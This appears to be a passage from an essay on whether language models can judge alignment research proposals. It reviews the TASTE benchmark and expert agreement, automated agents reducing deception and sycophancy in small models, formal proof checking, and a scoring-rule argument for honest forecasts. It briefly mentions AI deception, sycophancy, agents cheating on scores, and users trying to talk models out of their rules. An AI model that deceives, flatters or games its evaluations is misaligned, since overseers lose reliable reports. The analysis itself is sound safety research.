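The study started with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for Anthropic's fellowship programme. A Claude model worked out what questions might have prompted them, then wrote 135 new proposals in answer to 45 such questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the new proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal got independent scores from four of them, who then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

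The test uses 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that researchers who hadn't taken part in the discussion would agree with that researcher's choice 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even Fable 5's result was barely distinguishable from guessing. The other models, including the newer Claude Opus 5, all scored within that range, the lowest at about 41%, so newer models were not clearly better judges on this task.

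One cause of the errors was that models gave a proposal too much credit for answering its question, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models improved by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and its overall 60% come from the same test conditions, it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18, which is worse than guessing. A judge with this bias would readily favor a naive proposal that stays on topic. Models' judgments also shifted when the order of the two proposals was reversed, in some cases by as much as 25 percentage points.

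*TASTE*'s comparison of models with researchers is not quite fair, because the researchers had discussed their judgements and the models had not. When a reader pointed this out on LessWrong, the reply conceded that it might be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had talked. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that neither they nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion.

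### How far experts agree

The researchers' results are more relevant to how much work refutation takes. Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals they preferred only 53% of the time. After discussion, the overall figure was 49%. Agreement reached 68% only when the researcher felt strongly confident, which happened in fewer than one in five comparisons.

Two people can agree only slightly more often than chance and still have some skill. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher independently picks it with probability *a*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

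agreement = *a*² + (1 − *a*)².

Agreement of 53% then means each researcher is right about 62% of the time, and agreement of 77% means about 87%. On these assumptions, the preferred answers in TASTE are wrong about 13% of the time, so a perfect judge would score 87% on the test. Fable 5, which scored 60%, would be picking the better proposal about 64% of the time.

A single expert's verdict after ten minutes is therefore weak evidence for a funder choosing between two reasonable projects. If she asks three experts who are each right 62% of the time and follows the majority, she will be right about 68% of the time, but this takes three times as many hours. She would do better to ask for a reason she can check, but writing it out is the slow part of a refutation.

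In recordings of the discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, 6% because both had found it confusing, and 9% because one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A short conversation can resolve most of these. Another 23% came from different expectations about how a technique would work or how future AIs would behave, and 21% from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Harms and Wentworth's argument about corrigibility came largely from different expectations, which may be why a long dialogue didn't settle it.

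TASTE probably understates how well experts would agree about naive proposals. The task is to pick the better of two projects, and the model-written proposals had already been through several rounds of selection. Two researchers might disagree about which of two decent projects is better but both immediately see what is wrong with rewarding an AI for smiles. The test also measures only opinions, since nobody carried out the projects to see which worked.

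### Work that a measurement or a proof can settle

Models do much better when they can test an idea and see the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic gave AI agents ten known failures to reduce in small models, including deception and sycophancy (the habit of telling users what they want to hear). For each failure, an agent had a model to work on, a fixed set of tests and a scoring formula. The agents' best methods reduced all ten failures and beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

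No expert had to read the agents' failed ideas, because a poor score was enough to reject them. This works only if the score can be trusted, so Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues looked for attempts to cheat. They also tried the best methods in open-ended audits and on a test the agents had not been working on. The improvements carried over, even to models up to 4.7 times larger.

*TasteVal* (2026) compares models with people at designing experiments, again using measured results. It recruited 24 people with relevant research experience and paid each to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two people attempted each task, and only the best attempt counted. The best model still beat them. Models may be worse at judging proposals without results to look at. But some of the gap in TASTE may also arise because experts' opinions are a poor guide to which projects would succeed.

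Mathematics has a stricter check for proofs written in a formal language such as Lean. People and language models can both write such proofs, and a computer program tests each step against fixed rules and rejects the proof if any step fails. A reader doesn't have to trust the author or even follow the argument, as long as the formal statement being proved matches the paper's claim. Mathematicians could therefore reject a thousand false proofs with almost no effort.

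### What part of an alignment proposal could a computer check?

Suppose someone proposes to make an AI honest by scoring its forecasts. The AI states a probability *q* that an event will happen. Its penalty is (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and *q*² if it doesn't. If the AI believes that the true probability is *p*, it expects a penalty of

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

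The last term doesn't depend on *q*, so the expected penalty is smallest when *q* = *p*. The AI therefore does best by reporting what it believes. A computer could check this proof in a moment, so no critic would need to spend time on it.

The theorem is about an AI that wants to keep its penalty small, and entry 16 of *AGI Ruin* says training can't be relied on to produce such an AI. People also have to find out what happened before they can apply the penalty. In ARC's example of the stolen diamond, people who didn't know about the theft would mark "the diamond is safe" as correct and penalize an AI that reported it stolen.

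| Claim in the proposal | How to check it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Honest forecasts have the smallest expected penalty | A computer-checked proof | Whether the trained AI wants a small penalty |
| The training makes a small model's forecasts more accurate | Run it and score the model on new questions | Whether the same is true of a far more capable model |
| The training is affordable | Measure the computing time | Whether it stays affordable for larger models |
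| The AI will be honest when people can't discover the answer | Partial tests, in which the researchers know the answer and the people doing the scoring don't | Whether the AI behaves the same way when nobody knows |
| Honest forecasts would prevent a disaster | Argument only | Who would act on the forecasts, and what other AI companies would do |

frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, gives further examples of the safety research that Carlsmith described as aiming to improve a number. Resistance to users who try to talk a model out of its rules is easy to score, and so are games in which investigators look for a flaw that someone has planted in a model. It is much harder to find a number for whether a technique will keep working on smarter models, and people still have to decide which numbers are worth improving.

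Naive proposals tend to fail in the parts of the table that a computer can't check. If the proposer supplies the proof and the measurements, a critic can go straight to those parts, which should shorten the refutation. But a language model can attach a correct proof to a plan that doesn't depend on it, and the critic then has to explain to the proposer why the proof is no reason to trust the AI.
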